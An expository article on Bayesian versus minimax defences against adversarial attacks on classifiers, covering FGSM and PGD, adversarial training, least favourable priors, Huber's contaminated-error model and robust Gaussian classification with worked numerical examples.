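# Bayesian approaches to adversarial robustness and the role of prior beliefs

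## What does it mean to treat an attack in a Bayesian way?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep making correct predictions when an opponent deliberately alters its data. The opponent may be a spammer who adds harmless words to an e-mail, or a fraudster who splits one large payment into several small ones. Most defenders prepare for the worst alteration the opponent could make. A Bayesian defender assigns probabilities to the possible alterations and, given the data, to the possible values of her model's parameters, then picks the answer that does best on average. It is far from obvious whether her beliefs about the attack or those about the parameters protect her.

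### Attacks and the worst-case defence

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input $x$ into $x'$ at prediction time, before the model receives it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, so the defender fits her model to corrupted data, which affects every later prediction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists both among the most widely studied attacks.

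Small changes to its inputs can make a classifier much less accurate. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked four standard spam filters on a public set of 4,601 e-mails. The random forest was the most accurate on clean mail (94.6%) and the least accurate under attack (66.3%), while naive Bayes went from least accurate (89.1%) to most accurate (77.4%). Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, ran a similar test on a malware classifier that uses 76 yes-or-no features of a program. Its accuracy fell from 69% on clean data to 53% when the attacker could change one feature, and to 42% with four.

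Researchers usually limit the attacker by an attack budget $\epsilon$, the largest size they allow for the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, as measured by a chosen norm. The Euclidean norm combines all the changes, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, while the maximum norm is the size of the largest single change, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. So a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 allows the small shift in every pixel but not the single-pixel change, and a Euclidean budget of 1 does the reverse.

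Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why faint changes across a whole input are dangerous. A linear model computes a weighted sum of its $n$ input coordinates. If the attacker shifts each coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though the maximum norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$.

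Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to neural networks. It moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the model's loss $L$, so that $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $y$ the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and projects the result back into the permitted region after each one, so that $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$. Gallego and colleagues used FGSM alone to cut a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99% to 62%.

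The standard worst-case defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases the model's loss on a given example. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data. If she brings that average close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation fools the model, whoever the attacker is and whatever he wants. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so defenders approximate it with PGD. In 2017 the best digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept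 more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and their classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) pointed to later evidence that training against PGD does not fully protect a network.

### Priors, posteriors and risk

A toy problem is enough to introduce the Bayesian vocabulary. Let $\theta$ be the unknown share of spam messages that contain a link. The defender inspects four spam messages and finds a link in three.

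Her prior $p(\theta)$ states what she believed about $\theta$ before looking. Suppose she held all shares equally plausible, so that $p(\theta) = 1$ between 0 and 1. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the data $D$ for each possible $\theta$, here $4\theta^3(1-\theta)$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, her updated belief:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid t)\,p(t)\,dt} = 20\,\theta^3(1-\theta).$$

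To forecast the next message she averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution, which for a model with inputs reads

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

The toy problem has no input $x$, and the forecast probability of a link is $2/3$. Using the observed share as the forecast would give $3/4$.

The risk of an estimator $\hat\theta$ is its average loss over the data sets that could arise, with the true $\theta$ held fixed. For squared error, it is $R(\theta, \hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta(D) - \theta)^2 \mid \theta\big]$. The observed share has risk $\theta(1-\theta)/4$, which peaks at $1/16$ when $\theta$ is one half.

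The defender doesn't know $\theta$, so she needs a way to compare estimators whose risk varies with $\theta$. She can average each estimator's risk over a prior $p(\theta)$. The Bayes risk is the lowest average that any estimator achieves, $\min_{\hat\theta} \int R(\theta, \hat\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$, and the Bayes estimator is the one that achieves it. Alternatively, she can consider only each estimator's maximum risk. The minimax risk is the lowest maximum that any estimator achieves, $\min_{\hat\theta} \max_\theta R(\theta, \hat\theta)$.

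If $k$ of four messages contain links and the prior is uniform, the Bayes estimator is $(k+1)/6$, and its risk is $1/36$ for every $\theta$. No estimator has a lower average risk under that prior, so none has a lower maximum risk, and $1/36$ is the minimax risk. The uniform prior is least favourable here, meaning that the lowest achievable average risk is at least as high under it as under any other prior. If the defender instead thinks a share $\theta$ near one half is more likely and adopts the prior $6\theta(1-\theta)$, her Bayes estimator is $(k+2)/8$. Its average risk is $1/40$ if her prior is right, but if no spam contains links, or all of it does, its risk is $1/16$, more than twice the minimax risk.

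Mądry and colleagues trace their formula back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It clearly resembles his, but the maximum is over a different quantity. In Wald's problem, the maximum is over $\theta$, an unknown fact about the world. In adversarial training, it is over $\delta$, an opponent's move, and the defender chooses $\theta$. A guarantee against an unfavorable $\theta$ therefore doesn't protect against a $\delta$ chosen by an attacker.

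### Where a probability can go

Bayesian methods usually place a probability distribution over the model's parameters. A Bayesian defender keeps a posterior over $\theta$ and averages predictions over it. Standard adversarial training keeps only the value of $\theta$ that minimises the worst-case loss. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) object that the minimax formula therefore has no built-in way to protect a whole predictive distribution.

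The defender can also be uncertain about the original input. She receives $x'$ but wants the label of $x$, so she needs $p(x \mid x')$, a distribution over possible originals. Gallego and colleagues offer two crude choices: treat all originals within some distance of $x'$ as equally likely, or give nearer ones more weight, on the assumption that the attacker prefers small changes. The defender then averages her classifier's answers over the possible originals. In adversarial training, she instead trains the model to give the same answer throughout the permitted region around each training example, then classifies $x'$ as received, without estimating $x$.

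A distribution over the perturbation is an attack channel, $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each altered input given the original. It may depend on $\theta$ because the attacker may know the model. The channel can be simple Gaussian noise or PGD with random settings. Worst-case training is the extreme case in which the channel puts all its probability on the most damaging perturbation. Arce and colleagues recover adversarial training from their model by using such a one-point channel and a single value of $\theta$.

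Spreading probability over many perturbations does not by itself make a model more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one kind of network on digits in several ways and then attacked it with FGSM. Without any defence, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. The error was 90.4% after training with uniform random noise of the same maximum size, and 86.2% after training with random shifts of plus or minus $\epsilon$ in each pixel. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%, though in a larger version of the network. Random noise helps little because noise with zero mean shifts the network's weighted sum by zero on average, while an attacker chooses every small change to push the sum in the same direction. A belief about the perturbation therefore helps only if it gives substantial probability to what an attacker would choose. A similar problem arises in evaluation. *Probabilistic Adversarial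 Training* (2026) scores a model by its performance on perturbations drawn from a distribution, and a model can score well on such a test even if one rare perturbation still defeats it.

The attacker who chooses the perturbation has his own goals and knowledge. In the minimax formula, his gain equals the defender's loss and he knows the model completely. With complete knowledge, the attack is white-box; in a black-box attack he can only send queries, and grey-box attacks lie between. But a fraudster's gain doesn't always equal the defender's loss. He gains when a fraudulent payment passes as legitimate, but not when an honest payment is classified as fraudulent. Gallego and colleagues use adversarial risk analysis, a decision method that models an opponent's unknown goals and beliefs with probabilities. They put one probability distribution on how much the attacker values each kind of error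 and another on his estimate of how the classifier will respond. They then derive the attack channel by solving his decision problem many times with values drawn from both distributions.

### Why a posterior over parameters does not describe an attacker

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and that in clean training data the word "meeting" appears in 10% of spam and 60% of legitimate mail. A message containing the word is spam with probability $0.1/(0.1+0.6)$, about 14%. If the defender has millions of training messages, her posterior over these rates has practically no uncertainty left. Bayesian inference about the parameters can do no more for her, and she delivers the message because it is probably legitimate.

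Now let spammers add "meeting" to a fraction $q$ of the spam that lacks it. The probability that a message with the word is spam becomes

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9q}{0.7 + 0.9q}.$$

At $q = 0.8$ this is 58%, so she should block the message. Blocking becomes the better choice once $q$ exceeds $5/9$. But she did not estimate $q$, and clean training data contain no information about it. In Gallego Alcalá's notation, a classifier that does not account for attacks computes the probability of a label given that the original input was $x'$, whereas the defender needs the probability given that the *received* input is $x'$. Deriving the second from the first requires a belief about the attack.

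Worst-case reasoning sets $q = 1$ and gives 62.5%. A Bayesian defender puts a distribution on $q$, and for a single message only its mean matters. This makes her vulnerable to a poor estimate of $q$. If she expects it to be around 0.3 and it is really 0.9, she keeps delivering spam.

Uncertainty about parameters might still help indirectly. A perturbed input may land where training data are scarce and plausible models can give different predictions, which makes the overall forecast less confident. Some researchers hoped that this would make Bayesian models robust without further effort. Arce and colleagues report that later attacks, some aimed directly at the posterior predictive distribution, have shown that robustness is not guaranteed.

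### The quarrel over common knowledge

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the problem its first systematic treatment, modelling it as a game in which the classifier and the adversary each maximise their own expected utility. The adversary's utility is what he gains when spam gets through minus the cost of the changes he makes, so he stops editing when the edits cost more than they bring in. For example, a spammer will not rewrite his message so much that it no longer sells anything.

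Computing a full equilibrium of this game is generally infeasible, because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Dalvi and colleagues therefore gave each side one move. The defender trains a naive Bayes filter as if nobody were attacking, the spammer finds the lowest-cost edit that gets his message past it, and the defender computes the best filter against that edit. This requires the defender to know the spammer's costs and gains, and the spammer to know the defender's filter, an assumption game theorists call common knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that it was unlikely to hold in practice, but expected that each side could at least make a rough guess.

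The "meeting" example illustrates the Bayesian critique. Under common knowledge, $q$ must be 0 or 1, because every spammer in this position adds the word if doing so costs less than a delivered message is worth, and none does otherwise. But a defender who does not know the cost, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the edit is worthwhile, should use $q = 0.8$.

As early as 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how he could learn enough about it to attack. Bayesian critics also question how much the defender knows about the attacker, who has good reason to hide his goals.

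Game theory's own approach is the Bayesian game, in which each player has private information and both share a prior over it. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, use one to find good classifiers when the defender does not know the attacker's objective. Rios Insua and colleagues object that the prior itself must then be common knowledge, which is no more plausible when the players conceal information from each other. Naveiro and colleagues had already dropped this requirement in *Adversarial classification* (2018), where the defender uses her own probabilities about the attacker, which he need not share.

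The drawback of this approach is a regress of beliefs. The attacker's actions depend on what he expects the defender to do, so she needs beliefs about his beliefs, and then about his beliefs about hers. Rios Insua and colleagues stop the regress at the level where she has no further information, and assign a non-informative distribution there.

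## When is the best worst-case estimator also a Bayes estimator?

In the example with four spam messages, the estimator $(k+1)/6$ was both the Bayes estimator for a uniform prior and the minimax estimator. In a wide range of problems, the estimator that minimises the largest risk is also the Bayes estimator for the least favourable prior. Ferrie and Blume-Kohout (2016) call this relation Bayes-minimax duality in *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances*. Many estimators with worst-case guarantees are therefore also Bayes estimators for some prior, though often one that nobody would hold.

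### A short proof

Let $\pi$ be a prior over $\theta$, $\hat\theta_\pi$ its Bayes estimator, and $r(\pi)$ its Bayes risk. Suppose the largest risk of $\hat\theta_\pi$ equals $r(\pi)$. Then for any other estimator $\hat\theta$,

$$\max_\theta R(\theta, \hat\theta) \;\ge\; \int R(\theta, \hat\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \;\ge\; r(\pi) \;=\; \max_\theta R(\theta, \hat\theta_\pi).$$

The first step holds because a maximum is never smaller than an average, and the second because no estimator has a lower average under $\pi$ than the Bayes estimator. So $\hat\theta_\pi$ is minimax. For any other prior $\pi'$,

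$$r(\pi') \;\le\; \int R(\theta, \hat\theta_\pi)\,\pi'(\theta)\,d\theta \;\le\; \max_\theta R(\theta, \hat\theta_\pi) \;=\; r(\pi),$$

so $\pi$ is least favourable. The assumption holds if the risk of $\hat\theta_\pi$ is the same for every $\theta$. It also holds if $\pi$ puts all its probability on values of $\theta$ where that risk is at its peak.

Even when the assumption fails, the Bayes risk of any prior is a lower bound on the minimax risk, and the largest risk of any estimator is an upper bound. With 25 messages instead of four, the uniform prior has a Bayes risk of $1/162$, about 0.0062, and the observed share has a largest risk of 0.01, so the minimax risk lies between these two values.

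### What the minimax theorem needs

The proof starts from a prior that happens to satisfy the assumption. The minimax theorem gives general conditions under which the two problems have the same value:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\hat\theta} \int R(\theta, \hat\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \;=\; \min_{\hat\theta} \max_\theta R(\theta, \hat\theta).$$

The left side never exceeds the right, but equality is harder to prove. Wald had introduced both the minimax criterion and least favourable priors by 1939. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, then showed that under weak conditions a statistician can replace any other procedure with a Bayes procedure whose risk is no higher at any $\theta$. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, weakened the conditions further and treated discrete and continuous data separately.

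*A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (Dytso, Goldenbaum et al., 2022) gives two conditions that together guarantee that a least favourable prior exists. The set of allowed priors must be compact, which roughly means that probability cannot drift off to infinity or towards a missing endpoint. The Bayes risk must also be upper semicontinuous, so that it cannot drop when a sequence of priors reaches its limit. Estimating a proportion between 0 and 1 from a finite number of trials under squared error meets both conditions.

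The statistician also needs to be able to mix estimators. Suppose $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, she has no data, and she loses 1 if she names the wrong value. Either fixed answer has a largest risk of 1, while no prior has a Bayes risk above $1/2$. If she can choose by tossing a fair coin, her largest risk falls to $1/2$, which matches the largest Bayes risk. Under squared error she doesn't need the coin, because she can answer $1/2$.

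If the parameter is unbounded, even randomising may not make the two sides of the equation equal. Let $\theta$ be any positive whole number, and let the statistician name a number $a$ and lose 1 if $\theta$ is larger. For any prior, she can pick $a$ large enough to make her average loss as close to 0 as she likes. But whatever $a$ she picks, some $\theta$ is larger, so her largest risk is 1. The left side is therefore 0 and the right side is 1.

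A milder failure occurs when she estimates an unrestricted mean $\theta$ from one measurement $x$ with a standard normal error. The estimator $x$ has risk 1 for every $\theta$ and is minimax. A normal prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ has Bayes risk $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$, which approaches 1 as $\tau$ grows, but no prior has a Bayes risk of exactly 1. The supremum of the Bayes risks over all priors therefore equals the minimax risk, but there is no least favourable prior, and the minimax estimator is only a limit of Bayes estimators.

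### A proportion

Suppose the defender inspects $n$ spam messages and finds a link in $X$ of them. Her prior is Beta$(a,a)$, with density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{a-1}$. Her Bayes estimator is $(X+a)/(n+2a)$, as if she had already seen $a$ messages with a link and $a$ without. Its risk is its variance plus its squared bias:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{n\theta(1-\theta) + a^2(1-2\theta)^2}{(n+2a)^2} = \frac{a^2 + (n-4a^2)\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(n+2a)^2}.$$

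The risk does not depend on $\theta$ when $a = \sqrt{n}/2$. For $n=4$, $a=1$ and the prior is uniform. For $n=25$, the prior is Beta$(2.5, 2.5)$ and the estimator is $(X+2.5)/30$, whose risk is $6.25/900$, or about 0.00694, for every $\theta$. By the short proof, this estimator is minimax and the prior is least favourable.

The observed share $X/25$ has risk $\theta(1-\theta)/25$, which peaks at 0.01 when $\theta$ is one half. The minimax estimator's largest risk is 31% lower. But the observed share has lower risk when $\theta(1-\theta) < 25/144$, which holds when $\theta$ is below about 0.224 or above about 0.776. If 2% of spam contains a link, the observed share's risk is 0.00078, about a ninth of the minimax estimator's.

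The minimax estimator's advantage in worst-case risk shrinks as the sample grows. At $n = 10{,}000$ its largest risk is only 2% lower than that of the observed share, which has lower risk unless the true proportion is between about 0.43 and 0.57. A statistician who uses the minimax estimator here accepts higher risk at most proportions to reduce it near one half, so she should consider whether proportions near one half are plausible.

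### A mean between two bounds

Now let $x$ be a single measurement of $\theta$ with a standard normal error, and suppose the statistician knows that $\theta$ lies between $-m$ and $m$. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that if this interval is no wider than about two standard deviations, the Bayes estimator for a two-point prior is the only minimax estimator. The prior gives probability one half to each endpoint. After the measurement, the odds of $m$ against $-m$ are $e^{2mx}$, so the posterior mean is

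$$\hat\theta(x) = m\,\frac{e^{mx} - e^{-mx}}{e^{mx} + e^{-mx}} = m\tanh(mx).$$

The short proof applies if the risk of this estimator peaks at the endpoints. According to Dou and van Eeden (2009), in *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean*, the risk peaks there up to $m \approx 1.057$, where the risk at the centre equals the risk at the endpoints. For a slightly larger $m$, moving some probability to the point $0$ raises the Bayes risk, so the two-point prior is no longer least favourable. For $m$ between 1.4 and 1.6, the least favourable prior is on the three points $-m$, $0$ and $m$. Dytso and colleagues credit M. N. Ghosh with proving in 1964 that the least favourable prior has finitely many points for any bounded interval.

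Using the bound on $\theta$ greatly reduces the worst-case risk, which is 1 for the raw measurement. In the comparisons by Dou and van Eeden, the largest risk of the minimax estimator is about 0.45 for $m=1$ and 0.20 for $m=0.5$. When $m$ is below about 0.52, even ignoring the data and always estimating zero has lower risk, at every permitted $\theta$, than maximum likelihood, which here moves $x$ to the nearest endpoint if it falls outside the interval.

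These results depend on the bound $m$ being correct. The estimate $m\tanh(mx)$ always lies between $-m$ and $m$, so if $m=1$ and the true mean is 3, the error always exceeds 2 and the risk exceeds 4. An attack budget has the same limitation, since a guarantee for perturbations up to $\epsilon$ does not cover larger ones.

Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2024), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, use the bounded-mean problem to combine two estimates of the same effect, one precise but possibly biased and the other unbiased but noisy. Their main example is the effect of an additional newspaper on turnout in US presidential elections. The precise estimate is 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09), and the unbiased one is 0.43 (standard error 0.14). The difference, $-0.17$, is a noisy measurement of the bias, with a standard error of about 0.107 if it is uncorrelated with the precise estimate,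 as it very nearly is. If the statistician believes the bias is at most one such standard error in magnitude, then $m=1$, the scaled difference is $-1.59$, and her estimate of the scaled bias is $\tanh(-1.59)$, or about $-0.92$. This is a bias of about $-0.099$ percentage points, so she corrects 0.26 to about 0.36.

For a researcher who can't name a bound on the bias, Armstrong and colleagues propose an estimator whose risk stays as close as possible, in percentage terms, to what she could achieve if she knew the tightest bound. In the newspaper example, its mean squared error is never more than 44% above that benchmark. It is also a Bayes estimator, for a least favourable prior under a reweighted loss, and its risk stays bounded however large the bias becomes.

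### Contaminated errors

The same argument can produce a least favourable distribution of *errors*. In 1964 Peter Huber studied repeated measurements $x_i$ of an unknown quantity $\xi$ when a fraction $\eta$ of the errors may be bad. (Statisticians usually write $\epsilon$ for this fraction, but $\epsilon$ already denotes the attack budget.) The error distribution is $F = (1-\eta)\Phi + \eta H$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal and $H$ can be any symmetric distribution.

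The sample mean performs badly when some errors are contaminated. Its variance, multiplied by the number of measurements, is 1 for clean errors. This rises to 5.95 if 5% of the errors come from a distribution with standard deviation 10, and it grows without limit as that standard deviation increases.

Huber considered estimators that minimise $\sum_i \rho(x_i - \xi)$ for some loss function $\rho$. With $\psi$ as the derivative of $\rho$, Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, a set of lecture slides, gives their large-sample variance on the same scale as

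$$V(\psi, F) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_F[\psi^2]}{\big(\mathbb{E}_F[\psi']\big)^2}.$$

The statistician wants the $\psi$ whose largest variance over all permitted $F$ is smallest. The least favourable error density, with $\varphi$ as the standard normal density, is

$$f_0(x) = \begin{cases} (1-\eta)\,\varphi(x), & |x| \le k,\\ (1-\eta)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|x|-k)}, & |x| > k. \end{cases}$$

It is Gaussian in the middle and has exponential tails. Maximum likelihood under $f_0$ minimises the sum of $-\log f_0$, which up to a constant is the Huber loss:

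$$\rho(t) = \begin{cases} t^2/2, & |t| \le k,\\ k|t| - k^2/2, & |t| > k. \end{cases}$$

Small errors count quadratically, as in least squares, and large ones only linearly. The cut-off $k$ follows from the requirement that the total probability is 1, or

$$\frac{1}{1-\eta} = \int_{-k}^{k} \varphi(x)\,dx + \frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}.$$

This gives a cut-off near 1.40 for 5% contamination and 0.862 for 20%. R Documentation's *Huber's Least Favourable Distribution*, a help page for the statistical software R, lists these two values.

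The proof again uses two inequalities. The first fixes the Huber loss, whose $\psi$ is $x$ clipped to the range from $-k$ to $k$. Contamination raises the variance most outside that range, where $\psi^2$ reaches its maximum $k^2$ and $\psi'$ is zero. All of $f_0$'s contamination lies there, so no permitted $F$ gives a larger variance. The second fixes $f_0$, under which no estimator of this kind has a lower variance than maximum likelihood. With 5% contamination, the guaranteed variance is about 1.26, and on uncontaminated data the Huber estimator's variance is only about 5% higher than that of the sample mean.

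The tails of $f_0$ are much lighter than Huber had expected. This is because an estimator can safely discount wild errors, so the most troublesome bad errors are those that look like the larger good ones.

Unlike the priors in the other examples, $f_0$ is a distribution of errors. There is no prior on $\xi$, and the solution is a maximum-likelihood estimate that is not derived from a posterior. Because $f_0$ resembles a belief about how the data may go wrong, it is closer to an attack channel than to a prior over parameters. This attack is weaker than training-data poisoning, because $H$ does not depend on individual measurements, whereas someone who poisons training data can choose which points to alter.

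### Computing a least favourable prior

Statisticians can write down a least favourable prior for only a few problems, so they search for one numerically. This is hard because the space of all priors is infinite-dimensional. Dytso and colleagues shrink this space for problems in which the data can take only $N$ different values.

Under squared error, the Bayes estimator depends on the prior only through two averages for each possible outcome, namely the outcome's overall probability and the average of $\theta$ times its likelihood. All priors that share these averages with a given least favourable prior have the same Bayes estimator, so their average risk is a linear function of the prior. This function reaches its maximum over the set at an extreme point, which is a prior with finitely many values. For a single parameter in a closed interval and $N$ possible outcomes, $2N-1$ values are enough.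 With 25 messages there are 26 possible counts, so some least favourable prior has at most 51 values.

This also means that a least favourable prior need not be unique. For four messages, the prior that puts probabilities $5/18$, $8/18$ and $5/18$ on 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 has the same first five moments as the uniform prior. The Bayes estimator depends only on these moments, so both priors lead to $(k+1)/6$ and both are least favourable.

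When the prior has finitely many values of $\theta$, Dytso and colleagues use projected gradient ascent to adjust their positions and probabilities to maximize the Bayes risk. The derivative of the Bayes risk with respect to the probability of a given $\theta$ is the risk of the current Bayes estimator at that $\theta$. Each step therefore shifts probability towards the values where the current estimator does worst, and the algorithm then recomputes the estimator. PGD uses the same method to find a damaging perturbation. For proportions estimated from one to ten trials, the algorithm returned evenly spaced values with unequal probabilities. For normal measurements, Dytso and colleagues first had to round and clip the data to make the number of outcomes finite.

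Ferrie and Blume-Kohout instead used an algorithm by Peter Kempthorne, which adds values to the prior one at a time and reoptimises after each addition. It stops when the average risk and the largest risk of the current Bayes estimator are nearly equal. The minimax risk lies between those two numbers, so the estimator's largest risk exceeds the minimax risk by at most the difference between them.

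Armstrong and colleagues fix a fine grid of values and search only over their probabilities. On a fixed grid, the Bayes risk is a minimum of linear functions of those probabilities, so it is concave and any local maximum is global. A search that also moves the grid points may stop at a local maximum that isn't global. But a grid with 100 values per parameter has $100^d$ points for $d$ parameters, so Armstrong and colleagues consider only low-dimensional problems. Searching directly over priors on a neural network's weights this way is infeasible.

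### A belief or a calculating device?

On one reading of the duality, the minimax user holds a prior whether or not she admits it. With 25 messages, her estimate is the same as if she had already seen two and a half messages with a link and two and a half without. A critic can fairly ask whether she believes that prior. If she knows that links are rare in spam, she is ignoring that knowledge. Wald's 1947 result strengthens the criticism, because if some Bayes procedure is always at least as good, she may as well choose among priors openly.

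On the other reading, the prior is only a device for finding the estimator. Ferrie and Blume-Kohout use it this way because the space of priors, though large, is far smaller than the space of estimators. There is good reason to deny that least favourable priors are beliefs, since they depend on how many messages the defender will read. For 25 messages the prior has a standard deviation of 0.20, and for 10,000 it is Beta$(50, 50)$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An opinion about spam should not become four times sharper because the defender *plans* to read more messages.

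The least favourable prior also depends on the loss function. When Ferrie and Blume-Kohout replaced squared error with a loss that measures how little the estimated and true distributions overlap, the least favourable Beta$(a,a)$ prior had $a \approx 0.44$ at every sample size, whereas under squared error $a = \sqrt{n}/2$. In the bounded-mean problem with $m=1$, the two-point prior assigns zero probability to every value strictly between $-1$ and $1$, even though the statistician adopted the minimax rule because she regards all of them as possible.

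Armstrong and colleagues accept both readings. They describe their estimators as Bayes estimators for particular priors and also recommend them to researchers who would rather not specify a full prior. They add an argument, which they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage, that people with different priors may be able to agree on a minimax decision. In their version, a committee sets the bound on the bias to satisfy its most sceptical member.

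The second reading better explains where these priors come from, because they depend on the sample size and the loss, and a belief about $\theta$ should depend on neither. The first reading is still a useful check, because the prior shows which cases the minimax estimator is built to handle. A defender who knows that those cases don't arise has good reason to use a different estimator.

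## How do Bayesian and minimax analyses compare when inputs are attacked?

Bayes-minimax duality can also hold when the maximum is taken over an attacker's possible moves. The least favourable distribution is then an attack channel, and the Bayes classifier for data attacked through that channel also has the best worst-case performance. An example with two Gaussian classes shows this with little algebra.

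### Two Gaussian classes

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the input $x$ be normal with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $\mu > 0$. The defender knows $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The attacker sees $x$ and $y$ and can move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon < \mu$.

Suppose the defender predicts $+1$ whenever $x > c$. The attacker can get a positive input misclassified if $x - \epsilon \le c$, and a negative one if $x + \epsilon > c$. Under the worst attack her error is therefore

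$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-(\mu-\epsilon)}{\sigma}\right) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-c-(\mu-\epsilon)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the ordinary error for two classes with means $\pm(\mu-\epsilon)$. It is smallest at $c=0$, where it equals $\Phi(-(\mu-\epsilon)/\sigma)$. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the error is 2.3% without an attack and 6.7% with a budget of 0.5.

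The comparison so far covers only thresholds. It extends to all classifiers through one fixed attack, which moves every positive input down by $\epsilon$ and every negative input up by $\epsilon$. The attacked inputs again form two normal classes, now with means $\pm(\mu-\epsilon)$. Their Bayes classifier is the threshold at 0, so every classifier has an error of at least 6.7% against this attack, and therefore against the worst one. The threshold at 0 never has an error above 6.7%, so it is minimax, and the fixed attack is least favourable. The short proof in the previous section works the same way, with a prior in place of the attack.

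The defender uses the same threshold with or without an attacker, so she can't recover any of the lost accuracy. Something similar happens in estimation. In *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, Chao and Dobriban (2023) let an adversary shift every observation, subject to a limit on the root-mean-square shift. They proved that the sample mean remains minimax for a normal mean, whatever the limit. Huber's estimator helps against a few large errors, but it has no advantage over the sample mean when every measurement is slightly wrong.

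With several features, equal noise in each and a Euclidean budget, the same formulas hold if $\mu$ is replaced by the length of the mean vector. With a maximum-norm budget, however, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) showed in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that the attacker should shrink each coordinate of the class mean towards zero by $\epsilon$, or to zero if it is already within $\epsilon$ of zero. Features whose means shrink to zero become useless, so the best robust classifier ignores them even though they help on clean data.

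Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give an extreme example with 10,000 features, unit noise and an attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.06. If one feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean 0, the error is about one in a billion with or without the attack. If every feature has mean 0.06, the error without an attack is the same, but the attacker can erase the whole signal, so no classifier does better than guessing.

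### Unequal classes

Now let a share $p$ of inputs be positive. The best threshold under attack is

$$c = \frac{\sigma^2}{2(\mu-\epsilon)}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, with the other numbers as before, the threshold is $-0.549$ without an attack and $-0.732$ with one. The attack brings the two classes closer together, so an input carries less evidence about its label and the prior over labels affects the threshold more. Without an attack, a defender would choose $-0.732$ if about 95% of inputs were positive.

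Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues derived this formula in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) and described the effect as an amplified class imbalance. In their example, with means of $\pm 1$ and 20% of inputs positive, a budget of 0.5 doubles the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for correlated features, finding that the attack shrinks the effective mean and leaves the log-odds of the classes unchanged.

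With unequal classes, no single classifier is best both with and without an attack. For $p=0.9$ the two thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold | Error without attack | Error under worst attack | Negatives misclassified under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.549$ | 1.22% | 3.53% | 17.1% |
| $-0.732$ | 1.31% | 3.37% | 22.1% |

The difference in total error is small here, but the robust classifier achieves its lower total by misclassifying more of the rare class. If the rare class is fraud, this may be the wrong trade-off, and the defender should weight the two kinds of error before computing a threshold.

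Dobriban and colleagues also proved that for any classifier, including a deep network, some threshold rule does at least as well both with and without the attack. More data or a larger model therefore can't remove the trade-off in this problem.

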